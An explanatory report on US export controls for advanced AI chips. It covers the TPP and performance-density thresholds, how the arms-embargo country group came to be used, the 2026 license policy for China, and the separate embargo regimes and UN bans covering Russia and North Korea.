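# Arms embargoes and the ban on advanced AI chip exports to Russia and North Korea

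## Which chips are restricted, and how does an export ban work?

An export control is a law that requires a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods abroad. The United States has long applied such controls to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses, and in October 2022 it extended them to the fastest chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Russia, North Korea and China are all on the US list of arms-embargoed countries, but China can obtain some of these chips under license, while Russia and North Korea can lawfully obtain almost none.

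Three federal departments administer the restrictions. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology, including AI chips. The State Department licenses weapons exports under separate rules. The Treasury Department runs financial sanctions, which freeze assets and forbid Americans to do business with the people and companies on its lists.

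### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. To recognize a truck in a photograph, a computer multiplies those numbers by the numbers that make up the image and adds the results, repeating this step, called a multiply-accumulate operation, billions of times. An AI chip carries out thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Training a large model, which means finding the right numbers, can take thousands of chips weeks. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, and a small one can run on a module smaller than a bank card.

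Armed forces have uses for both ends of that range. At the small end, a drone carries a target-recognition model trained on pictures of military vehicles, which can pick out a tank in the camera feed even when jamming has cut the link to the pilot. At the large end, intelligence agencies use models in a data center to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, or to compare satellite photographs and find what has moved.

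US officials worry mostly about the data center. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things that advanced models could help an adversary with. (The rule has "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where older texts have "AI". An executive order changed the official term.)

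### The performance thresholds

BIS lists sensitive goods in the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a classification number. The two most relevant entries are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers. According to the law firm Cleary, the first paragraph of 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing chips that meet the main 3A090 limits, so these chips remain controlled when they are built into a server. "Advanced AI chip" means a chip, or a computer containing one, above the thresholds of these two entries.

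BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first version of the chip controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones and added matching paragraphs to nine other entries on the list, so that the controls would also cover equipment listed under a different number.

The criteria rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprints the whole 3A090 entry, defines it this way:

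TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets normally include this doubling, so the score is usually the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts, and if it contains several processing units, their scores are added together.

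The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could stay under the TPP limit by ordering many small modern chips and wiring them together. The entry combines the two measures.

| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
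| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A hypothetical data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimeters of silicon has a density of about 6.7, so it falls under paragraph a. If the same performance is spread over 500 square millimeters, the density is 4 and the chip falls under paragraph b. At 1,000 square millimeters, the density is 2 and the chip falls under neither paragraph.

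An exception for consumer hardware keeps a chip outside paragraphs a and b if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density, and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, scores more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the model's developers have set the numbers involved to zero. The regulation requires the speed without the shortcut (the "dense" speed), which is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, for 8-bit operations, gives a score of 15,832. At 16 bits the H200 runs half as fast but the multiplier doubles, so the score is the same.

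The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia module for robots, cameras and drones. Nvidia rates the 8-gigabyte version at up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations per second, again with sparsity. The dense speed is about 33.5 trillion and the TPP about 268, roughly a sixth of the lowest number in the table and a sixtieth of the H200's TPP. The module can run a target-recognition model, but it falls below the thresholds for an advanced AI chip. Shipping it to Russia or North Korea is still restricted under separate country rules, which also cover much simpler electronics.

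These calculations depend on the designer reporting the chip's specifications honestly on its data sheet. To guard against false data sheets, BIS requires foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, to presume that any advanced logic chip they want to export falls under 3A090.a. A foundry can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS recognizes or, in some cases, by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut it when the designer is in a country where the chips need a license.

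### From an order to a decision

Suppose a distributor in California receives an order for a hundred H200s. It must first classify the chips, which fall under 3A090.a by the calculations above.

Next, the exporter checks the destination. Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives one or more reasons for control, and for most goods the exporter looks those up in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X means the item needs a license for that country. For the main control on advanced AI chips, which BIS files under "regional stability", the regulations instead name whole groups of countries directly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the license requirement now covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,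 Thailand and Brazil. The D groups list countries that raise national security (D:1), missile (D:4) and arms-embargo (D:5) concerns. Germany is not covered, so a German address does not by itself trigger the requirement.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on the user and the use. BIS publishes lists of companies and organizations to which exports require a license, even for goods others may buy freely. Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, also trigger a license requirement. Exports of these chips to a company based in an arms-embargoed country, or with a parent based in one, need a license even if the branch receiving them is in another country. An exporter cannot protect itself by not asking about the buyer or the use, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes having reason to know.

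If any of these checks produces a license requirement, the distributor looks for a license exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. If none fits, it has to apply for a license, and officials decide the application under the license review policy. That policy determines whether a license requirement amounts to a ban. Sales of an H200 to a Malaysian buyer and a North Korean one both require a license, but the North Korean sale is far less likely to be approved.

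China shows the whole range within one country. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains four different standards for goods going there:

- High-bandwidth memory for a plant in China whose owner is based outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau gets a *presumption of approval*. Officials start from yes.
- Chips of the H200's class, exported from the United States, get *case-by-case review*. Officials weigh each application on its facts, with no set answer.
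- Faster AI chips get a *presumption of denial*. Officials start from no, and the applicant has to give them a reason to depart from it.
- Firearms and most satellite equipment meet a *policy of denial*. The government has already decided to refuse the whole category, and an applicant's particular circumstances will rarely matter.

The difference between a presumption of denial and a policy of denial is a matter of degree. In principle, a good enough case can overcome a presumption, while a policy of denial usually allows approval only where the rule itself provides an exception. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used both. BIS never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it. The rule set a presumption of denial for exports of any amount to arms-embargoed countries. For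 most other countries, except close allies, it set a presumption of approval up to 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H200s) and a policy of denial above that.

Case-by-case review can also be restrictive. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth into that category for China in January 2026, with a long list of conditions. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, though testing a sample is enough. The applicant must also list any remote users in eight places, including Russia and North Korea.

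Even so, BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when there is no presumption of denial. Much of the effect of such a presumption comes from discouraging applications, so a low number of refusals in license statistics can simply mean that few companies applied.

A fully restricted destination is a country for which every advanced AI chip needs an export license and BIS normally refuses applications. "Banned" is shorthand for this, since BIS can still legally approve a license.

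### Exports, reexports, transfers and diversion

The EAR still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. When the California distributor ships its H200s to a data center in Malaysia, the shipment is an export. If the data center later sells them to a buyer in Kazakhstan, the shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport. If it sells them to another firm in Malaysia, the sale is a transfer within the country. Each of the three can require its own license, whatever the seller's nationality.

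Whether a shipment counts as an export or a reexport can decide whether it gets a license. The January 2026 relaxation for China applies only to exports from the United States, and reexports of the same chips still face a presumption of denial. Most of Nvidia's chips are made abroad. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an H200 made overseas must therefore enter the United States, and incur a 25% duty, before it can be exported to China under the easier standard.

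For many years the definition of "export" also had a gap. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, because no hardware or software changed hands. The law firm Wiley traces that history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the November 2026 rule only partly closes the gap.

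Diversion means that a controlled item has reached a destination or user other than the one the parties declared or the license permitted. If the Malaysian data center told the distributor it would keep the H200s and then sent them on to Russia, the second shipment was both a reexport and a diversion. The original export may still have been lawful, with a correct classification, a real address and a valid license. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for adding Malaysia and the other four countries to the license requirement in November 2026. It exempted sales there to companies with American headquarters or parents, provided that the seller reports them.

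## What does being on the US arms-embargo list change for an AI chip?

BIS began using the US arms-embargo list in its rules for AI chips in 2023. Since then, the default has been to deny a license to send an advanced AI chip to a country on the list, though officials can still approve one. In January 2026, BIS began applying a less strict standard to some sales to China, which remains on the list.

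### A list made for weapons

The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Section 126.1 lists the countries to which the department refuses to license exports as a matter of policy. The United States listed some of them on its own initiative and others because of the United Nations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), any arms deal that a UN Security Council embargo forbids is also illegal under the ITAR, both for Americans abroad and for anyone in the United States.

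Country Group D:5 is the Commerce Department's copy of that list. It dates from BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), a rule that began moving less sensitive military goods, including many aircraft and engine parts, from the State Department's control to Commerce's. These goods became the "600 series" of the Commerce Control List. Commerce's rules are generally more flexible than the State Department's, so BIS used D:5 to keep the move from making these goods easier to send to embargoed countries.

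Exporters lost most license exceptions for 600 series goods going to a D:5 country, and officials had to decide applications in line with the State Department's embargo on that country. The rules were also stricter for foreign products with American parts. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2013), a foreign-made item could normally contain up to 25% American content before the EAR applied to it, but the limit was zero for 600 series parts bound for D:5 countries.

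Being in D:5 changed much less for civilian goods. The group has consequences only where another rule refers to it. Venezuela was already in D:5 in 2019, when BIS decided to remove license exceptions for a wider range of exports. To do so, BIS had to place the country in a second group, D:1 (Federal Register, 2019).

The State Department decides which countries are on the list. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table of country groups, carries a note that the State Department's version prevails if the two differ. They sometimes appear to differ, so a careful exporter has to check both. For example, Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes*, an undated guide to section 126.1, includes Ethiopia, which has no row in BIS's table of D countries.

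### Russia, North Korea and China on the list

D:5 has about twenty members. Six of them, including Russia and North Korea, are marked in every column of the D table: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile, and arms embargo. D:5 also includes China, Iran, Cuba, Syria, Haiti, Somalia, the Central African Republic and Zimbabwe. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. BIS added it to the chip controls in January 2023 because it is part of China and buyers could have routed chips through it.

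North Korea has been in D:5 since BIS created the group. American restrictions on trade with the country go back to the Korean War, and the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

The State Department added Russia to the arms-embargo list on March 18, 2021, almost a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It did so because the Secretary of State had determined on March 1 that the Russian government had used chemical weapons in violation of international law or against its own nationals. The finding followed the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2021) made it US policy to refuse arms licenses for Russia, though the department could still approve licenses case by case for government space cooperation and, until that September, for commercial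 space launches.

In *Russia* (2021), a notice issued the same day, BIS explained that any country in section 126.1 also counts as a D:5 country. The notice's main restrictions came from the chemical weapons law and had little to do with D:5. BIS set a presumption of denial for goods it controls for national security reasons and suspended three license exceptions. But applications to supply parts for the safety of passenger planes, or to supply the Russian subsidiaries of American companies, kept the earlier, milder standard. Most consumer electronics still needed no license.

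China is on the list for a third reason, the US embargo that followed the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The State Department's policy on weapons was slightly stricter for China than for Russia. Section 126.1 has one table for countries without special exceptions and another for countries with them. In 2021 China and North Korea were in the first table, while the State Department put Russia in the second because of space cooperation. For AI chips, however, China has the exception instead of Russia.

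### How the list came to cover AI chips

BIS began with a rule aimed at one country and turned to the arms-embargo list a year later.

| Rule | Where the main AI chips need a license | Standard for D:5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China (and Macau from January 2023) | The rule did not use D:5 |
| October 2023 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except close partners | Presumption of denial |
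| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | Every foreign country | Presumption of denial |
| January 2026 | No change | Presumption of denial, but case-by-case review for some exports to China |

The October 2022 rule named China directly. BIS said the Chinese armed forces would use AI to plan operations, jam radar and analyze intercepted signals, and would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Sections 746.8 and 746.4 of the EAR already placed broad restrictions on Russia and North Korea, respectively.

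A year later, BIS extended the license requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding close partners such as Israel, and cited the risk of diversion to China and Macau. Russia and North Korea therefore came under the main AI chip rule largely because chips sent there might be passed on to China.

D:5 began to matter for AI chips with the 2023 rule, which required licenses for exports to both Kazakhstan and Belarus. Kazakhstan is in D:1 but not in D:5, so applications to export to an ordinary Kazakh company had a presumption of approval. Belarus is in D:5, so applications to export the same chips to a Belarusian company had a presumption of denial. The rule also covered companies from D:5 countries when they operated elsewhere, because BIS feared that Chinese firms would train AI models in data centers abroad.

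BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for the main AI chips to everywhere outside the United States. It sorted the world into three groups. Companies from eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without applying for a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. Most other countries got a license exception for small orders and a national quota for larger ones. D:5 countries and Macau got neither, and BIS wrote that it was making "no changes" to the strict rules for them.

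The groups reflected how many chips BIS considered a risk. For most of the world, it worried about clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. For the D:5 countries and Macau, which it called "countries of concern", it had concluded that even small numbers of chips could help military and intelligence services.

Companies were to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Days before, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent describes in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But BIS did not immediately remove the text from the regulations. ArentFox Schiff pointed out in January 2026 that the worldwide requirement was still there, though it had no practical effect.

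That left exporters unsure which parts of the older rules had survived. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries from one section of the EAR to another, and some in the industry wondered whether BIS had suspended that requirement too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes BIS guidance that the requirement, which predates the AI Diffusion Rule, remained in force. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* traces it to November 2023, when the expanded version of the 2022 controls took effect.

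### The January 2026 exception for China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. BIS changed the license review policy to match on January 15, 2026.

To meet the new standard's technical limits, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory. It often determines how fast a chip can run a large model, because the processor has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory.

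BIS gave two examples of chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well within both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X's score of about 20,900 is close to the first limit, and its bandwidth is about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits and still faces a presumption of denial.

The new policy appears at first to exclude all Chinese companies. China is in D:5, and the same paragraph of the regulations sets a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and for companies headquartered there.

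Section 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(A)(1) starts with an exception that allows case-by-case review for exports of chips below the limits to users "located in China or Macau", if the applicant supplies the required certifications. It then applies the presumption of denial to all "other applications" for the D:5 countries, Macau and companies from them. The presumption therefore does not apply to applications that qualify for the exception.

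BIS made two further changes to keep other review rules from overriding the exception. If an application fits more than one review policy, the paragraph containing the exception prevails. BIS also added the exception to section 744.23, which restricts chips for certain supercomputers and chip factories and has its own review standards. Without that addition, an official could have reviewed an application case by case under one section and presumed denial under the other.

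The exception depends on where the buyer is. A Shanghai company can apply for H200s at its Shanghai data center under the easier standard, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a data center in Singapore. This is odd, because American officials can visit a data center in Singapore more easily than one in Shanghai, but it follows from the rule's text. BIS's introduction to the rule also describes the remaining restriction as applying to such companies outside D:5 countries and Macau.

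A Russian buyer in Moscow has no such route. Russia is in D:5, like China, but the first sentence does not mention Russia, so an application for the same H200 falls under "all other applications", as does one for North Korea, Iran or Haiti. Chinese buyers can also lose the exception. If the exporter neither supplies the certifications nor commits to supplying them before shipment, the presumption of denial applies again.

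### A strong default that BIS can change

The chip rule therefore sets a strong default against licenses for D:5 countries, but not a full ban, because officials can still approve an application. BIS can also change the default for one country, as it did for China, without changing the arms embargo.

BIS can make such a change quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it revise its controls without a public comment period. It filed the January 2026 rule on a Tuesday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. Neither the State Department nor Congress had to take China off any list.

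Even under the weapons embargo, officials can approve some licenses. In 2013 a commenter asked BIS to leave countries whose embargoes had limited exceptions out of the new group. BIS refused, arguing that a general policy of denial still gave officials enough discretion to approve a license when national security and foreign policy supported one. It also promised to follow the State Department's detailed policy for each country when it reviewed 600 series goods.

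The chip rule has no such detail. Apart from the exception for China and Macau, it sets one standard for every D:5 country, however broad or narrow the arms embargo. Iraq is on the list, but its air force flies American F-16s because the embargo allows arms sales to the Iraqi government. An Iraqi university that wants a few H200s for medical research still starts from a presumption of denial.

Sections 746.8 and 746.4 would still restrict AI chip exports to Russia and North Korea even if BIS dropped D:5 from the chip rule.

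### Does a weapons list make sense for chips?

The case for using D:5 starts from the fact that the same AI chip, such as an H200, can help design either a drug or a missile, and its maker cannot build a version that does only the first. The argument is that if the United States will not sell weapons to a country's government, it should be slow to sell that country's companies chips that can help design weapons or sort through intercepted messages. BIS also cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

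In the public comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter argued that controls on the newest chips would have little effect on Chinese weapons because they mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles do, and so do the supercomputers that engineers use to design advanced weapons. This answer is more convincing for the supercomputers. A missile needs a small, tough processor, while its designers may need thousands of fast ones to simulate the airflow around it. So the military argument for the controls is strongest for countries with both a serious weapons program and the engineers to run a large computing center.

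Many D:5 countries have neither, and this is the main objection to using the list. The US added countries for reasons unrelated to computing, including Russia over the use of a nerve agent, China over a massacre of protesters, and several African countries over civil wars. Countries can also stay on the list after relations improve. BIS took Sudan out of its group of terrorism-supporting countries in January 2021, but Sudan remained in D:5, according to UCLA's summary of that year's rule changes. The Central African Republic faces the same presumption of denial as North Korea, though it has no AI program that could concern the Pentagon.

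BIS's reasoning from 2013 supports the objection. Commenters had complained that the EAR contained too many similar country lists, and one suggested a single limit on American content for both D:5 and another group of restricted countries. BIS declined, reasoning that the 600 series goods D:5 covered were distinctly military and deserved stricter treatment than other exports. Ten years later, it applied the list to AI chips, which hospitals and banks buy.

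The list also leaves out places that matter for diversion. Malaysia and Singapore are not in D:5, although Morrison Foerster says they are among the five countries that BIS has added by name to the chip license requirement.

Defenders of the list can reply that including too many countries does little harm. Haiti and Somalia buy few AI chips, and a buyer there can still apply for a license. Leaving such countries out could be worse, since a trader might set up a company in one of them, order a few hundred chips and send them on to Russia or China. D:5 is also practical because exporters already know it and the State Department keeps it up to date.

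This reply justifies a license requirement better than it justifies a presumption of denial, because any license requirement lets officials stop a suspicious order. In 2023 BIS dealt with the risk of diversion through Kazakhstan by requiring licenses there with a presumption of approval. A presumption of denial needs a further reason, and the military argument does not provide one for Haiti. The presumption also discourages honest buyers from applying. An exception for small orders, like the one that the AI Diffusion Rule offered most other countries, would largely solve that problem, but smugglers could exploit it unless BIS kept track of the total.

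The objection is weak for Russia and North Korea. Both have nuclear weapons, missile programs, and armed forces that would benefit from better computing. Both are also in D:1 and D:4, so exports to them would need licenses under the chip rule even without D:5, the arms-embargo column. If BIS designed a list from scratch for AI chips, it would almost certainly include them.

The list is harder to defend on military grounds in China's case. BIS wrote the first chip controls to hold back China's armed forces, and in 2025 it still said that even small numbers of chips were dangerous in D:5 countries. A year later it created a way for Chinese buyers to obtain up to half as many of a given chip as American customers had received. The certifications for these sales exclude military users, but BIS had warned in 2023 that China's policy of merging civilian and military technology made such users hard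 to identify.

BIS justified the new policy by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. ArentFox Schiff quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, as saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. These are arguments for selling to a large market, and BIS accepted them without disputing that China's military would like the chips. The rule contains no such argument for Russia or North Korea. They appear only among the places whose remote users an applicant must report.

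## Why are Russia and North Korea closed when China is not?

The AI chip rule was the main barrier to selling the H200 to Chinese buyers, so BIS could make sales possible by amending a few paragraphs. Russia and North Korea are also restricted by Part 746 of the EAR, "Embargoes and Other Special Controls", which has a section for North Korea (746.4) and one for Russia and its ally Belarus (746.8), but none for China.

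The two sections cover far more than AI chips. A school in Shanghai can normally buy an American office laptop without anyone applying for a license, while a state school in Moscow or Pyongyang cannot. The requirements are also cumulative, so an application to send an advanced AI chip to Moscow has to pass both the chip rule and section 746.8.

### North Korea: a license for nearly everything

BIS's *North Korea* (section 746.4) requires a license for every item subject to the EAR except food and medicine classified as EAR99, so even a spare part for a hospital scanner needs one. EAR99 is the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but not specifically listed on the Commerce Control List, such as pencils and most furniture. According to BIS's guidance page, *North Korea export controls*, bottled water and vitamins count as food, but cigarettes, alcohol and chewing gum do not.

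The restrictions on North Korea are newer than its long hostility with the United States would suggest. *Easing of Export Restrictions on North Korea* (June 2000), a rule from BXA, the agency that later became BIS, let exporters send most EAR99 goods to North Korea without a license. It also replaced a policy of denial with case-by-case review for some listed goods going to civilian buyers.

North Korea's weapons tests ended that policy. The country launched a series of ballistic missiles in July 2006 and tested a nuclear device that October. BIS's *North Korea* (2007), the rule that created section 746.4, took effect on January 26, 2007. BIS was carrying out both a new UN resolution and the Arms Export Control Act, which requires sanctions once the president determines that a country outside the recognized nuclear powers has set off a nuclear device. President Bush had made that determination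 in December 2006. The required sanctions include a ban on exports of specific dual-use goods.

Although section 746.4 imposes an embargo, its default is case-by-case review. The exceptions are a general policy of approval for blankets, heating oil and most medical devices, and a general policy of denial for weapons, luxury goods and items on the UN's nuclear and missile lists. BIS treated some computers as luxuries too, but in 2007 it exempted laptops from the luxury-goods policy if they were going to genuine relief organizations.

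For other goods on the Commerce Control List, officials turn to section 742.19, reproduced in BIS's *Anti-terrorism*. It lists goods for which BIS will generally deny a license to any buyer in North Korea, civilian or military. The list includes microprocessors that can perform half a billion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second, which an ordinary desktop processor of the late 1990s could do. If the operations are 64-bit, this limit equals a total processing performance of about 0.03, while the lowest figure in the AI chip thresholds is 1,600. The H200 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, 68,000 times the limit.

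BIS wrote the original list in 2000, long before anyone trained large AI models on graphics chips, so whether such a chip is a "microprocessor" may be open to argument. Winning that argument would not help a seller much, because the list also includes digital computers above a similarly low limit, which covers a server full of H200s, and the AI chip rule would still presume denial for a bare chip.

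Parts of six license exceptions still apply to North Korea, but none would let an institute there equip a data center. Journalists can take equipment to Pyongyang, travelers can carry personal baggage, and people can send gift parcels that contain no luxuries. The other three exceptions cover certain officials, visiting civil aircraft, and the software and instructions needed to operate lawfully exported goods.

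The Treasury Department separately enforces Executive Order 13722 of 2016, which bars Americans from exporting goods, services or technology to North Korea without authorization. In practice, BIS decides whether goods can be exported. An exporter with a BIS license does not need a second license for the ordinary steps of the same deal, according to *North Korea Sanctions*, a page from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC.

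### The UN bans on North Korea

American export law applies to goods under American jurisdiction, while the UN resolutions on North Korea apply to chips from any country. The Security Council adopted the resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it make decisions that bind all 193 member states. Russia and China voted for all four of the most relevant resolutions.

Resolution 1718 of October 2006 imposed the arms embargo on North Korea (United Nations, 2006). Every state must prevent the country from obtaining seven kinds of heavy weapons, from battle tanks to missiles, and their spare parts. States must also block luxury goods and items on several lists related to nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs.

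A government has to stop sales from its territory, sales by its citizens anywhere, and deliveries by ships or aircraft under its flag, even if the goods come from another country. It must also prevent training and technical help with the banned military and weapons-program items. But the 2006 embargo covered a commercial computer chip only if it matched an entry on one of the lists or was a part for one of the weapons.

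Resolution 2270 closed some of that gap in March 2016, after another nuclear test. It requires states to block any item except food or medicine if they determine that it could directly contribute to the operational capabilities of North Korea's armed forces (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2016). Chips for a military intelligence center would clearly fall under this rule.

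This catch-all has a weakness, since each government decides for itself whether a sale is covered. If a government believes a buyer who claims to run a weather service, the catch-all does not require it to stop the sale. A state can also allow a purely humanitarian sale if it tells the UN's sanctions committee in advance, and the committee can approve individual sales. The resolution's other provisions are stricter. They extend the arms embargo to small arms and require states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea.

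The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)*, adopted that November, requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent the North Korean government or have its official sponsorship. Medical exchanges are exempt. A project in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing can go ahead only if the sanctions committee finds that it will not help North Korea's nuclear or missile programs.

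In other fields, which probably include most AI research, the partner country can make that finding itself and notify the committee in advance. A Chinese university could lawfully work on machine translation with a North Korean state university if the Chinese government made the finding and notified the committee first. Resolution 2321 also required the committee to adopt a list of dual-use goods relevant to conventional weapons, and states must keep those goods from North Korea.

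The most important resolution for chips came in December 2017, after North Korea tested another ballistic missile. Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* requires all states to prohibit supplying North Korea with "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". Customs services worldwide use HS codes to classify goods. Chapter 84 includes computers and chapter 85 includes integrated circuits, so a customs officer can apply the ban without knowing how fast a chip is or what the buyer wants it for. The ban covers an H200, a Chinese-made AI chip and the small Jetson module.

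The wording is open to some argument, because few people would call a graphics card industrial machinery. NK News' *Resolution 2397 bans N. Korea from buying all machinery, electronics, vehicles* read the ban broadly when the resolution came out, and that reading fits the text better. The Council named two whole customs chapters, as it did for vehicles and metals in the same sentence, and the only exception in the paragraph is for spare parts that keep North Korea's civilian passenger planes safe. Elsewhere the resolution lets the committee exempt particular activities, mainly so that aid organizations can work.

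Each government has to enforce the bans through its own laws and customs service. Some had reservations from the start. In the 2006 debate, Argentina said it did not intend to legislate on dual-use materials, and China objected to cargo inspections. Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the UN expert panel that monitored compliance, but the bans have no expiry date. Lifting them would require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

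### Russia: a policy of denial with exceptions

BIS created section 746.8 on February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a license for everything in categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List, which include electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4). BIS added the remaining categories on April 8, according to *Current State Of US Export Controls* (2025), a summary of the Russia rules by the law firm BakerHostetler.

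When BIS created entries 3A090 and 4A090 that October, they therefore belonged to categories that already required a license for Russia.

eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* has the text of section 746.8 as it stood in July 2026. Under paragraph (a)(1), anyone who wants to export, reexport or transfer an item to or within Russia needs a license if the item has any classification number on the Commerce Control List. The speed of a chip makes no difference. Other paragraphs cover goods without a classification number, which an exporter has to look up by customs code. BakerHostetler counted more than 2,600 entries in the list of industrial goods alone in January 2025.

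Paragraph (b) sets a policy of denial, but officials review some applications case by case and ask whether the deal would benefit the Russian government or defense sector. The main categories are:

- health and safety, including the safety of aircraft, ships and civil nuclear plants
- humanitarian needs, mainly medical and agricultural goods
- cooperation between governments, including in space
- civil telecommunications networks, if the applicant is a company from a partner country
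- Russian subsidiaries of companies from the United States and partner countries
- foreign companies that are closing their Russian operations and need to dispose of goods

Suppose the Moscow subsidiary of a German carmaker wants eight H200 chips. Germany is in Country Group A:5, one of two lists of partner countries that section 746.8 uses, so a wholly owned subsidiary of a German company gets case-by-case review under that section. But because the chips would be going to Russia, the application also faces a presumption of denial under the AI chip rule. The subsidiary has a better chance of getting a license for an ordinary office server, which the AI chip rule does not cover.

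India and Turkey are on the A:5 partner list although neither has joined the sanctions, so the wholly owned Russian subsidiary of an Indian software company gets the same milder review as a German company's subsidiary. A company headquartered in Russia does not get this review, though it could still apply for a license for items such as medical equipment.

Several license exceptions also remain, including ones for reporters' equipment, personal baggage, some consumer communications devices and certain medical devices. Like the exceptions for North Korea, they are of little use to anyone building a computing center.

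Section 746.8 is stricter for the Russian military and the organizations that buy for it. BIS marks certain organizations on its Entity List with "footnote 3", and paragraph (a)(3) requires a license for a wide range of foreign-made goods meant for them, wherever the seller ships the goods. Officials apply a policy of denial "in all cases", including those in the humanitarian and subsidiary categories. No license exception applies unless the organization's entry on the list allows it.

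BIS moved 45 Russian organizations onto the Entity List with the original rule. It also began requiring licenses for nearly all goods subject to the EAR when the buyer is a Russian military user, including goods too simple to be on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (August 2024) widened the rule on foreign-made goods for military users.

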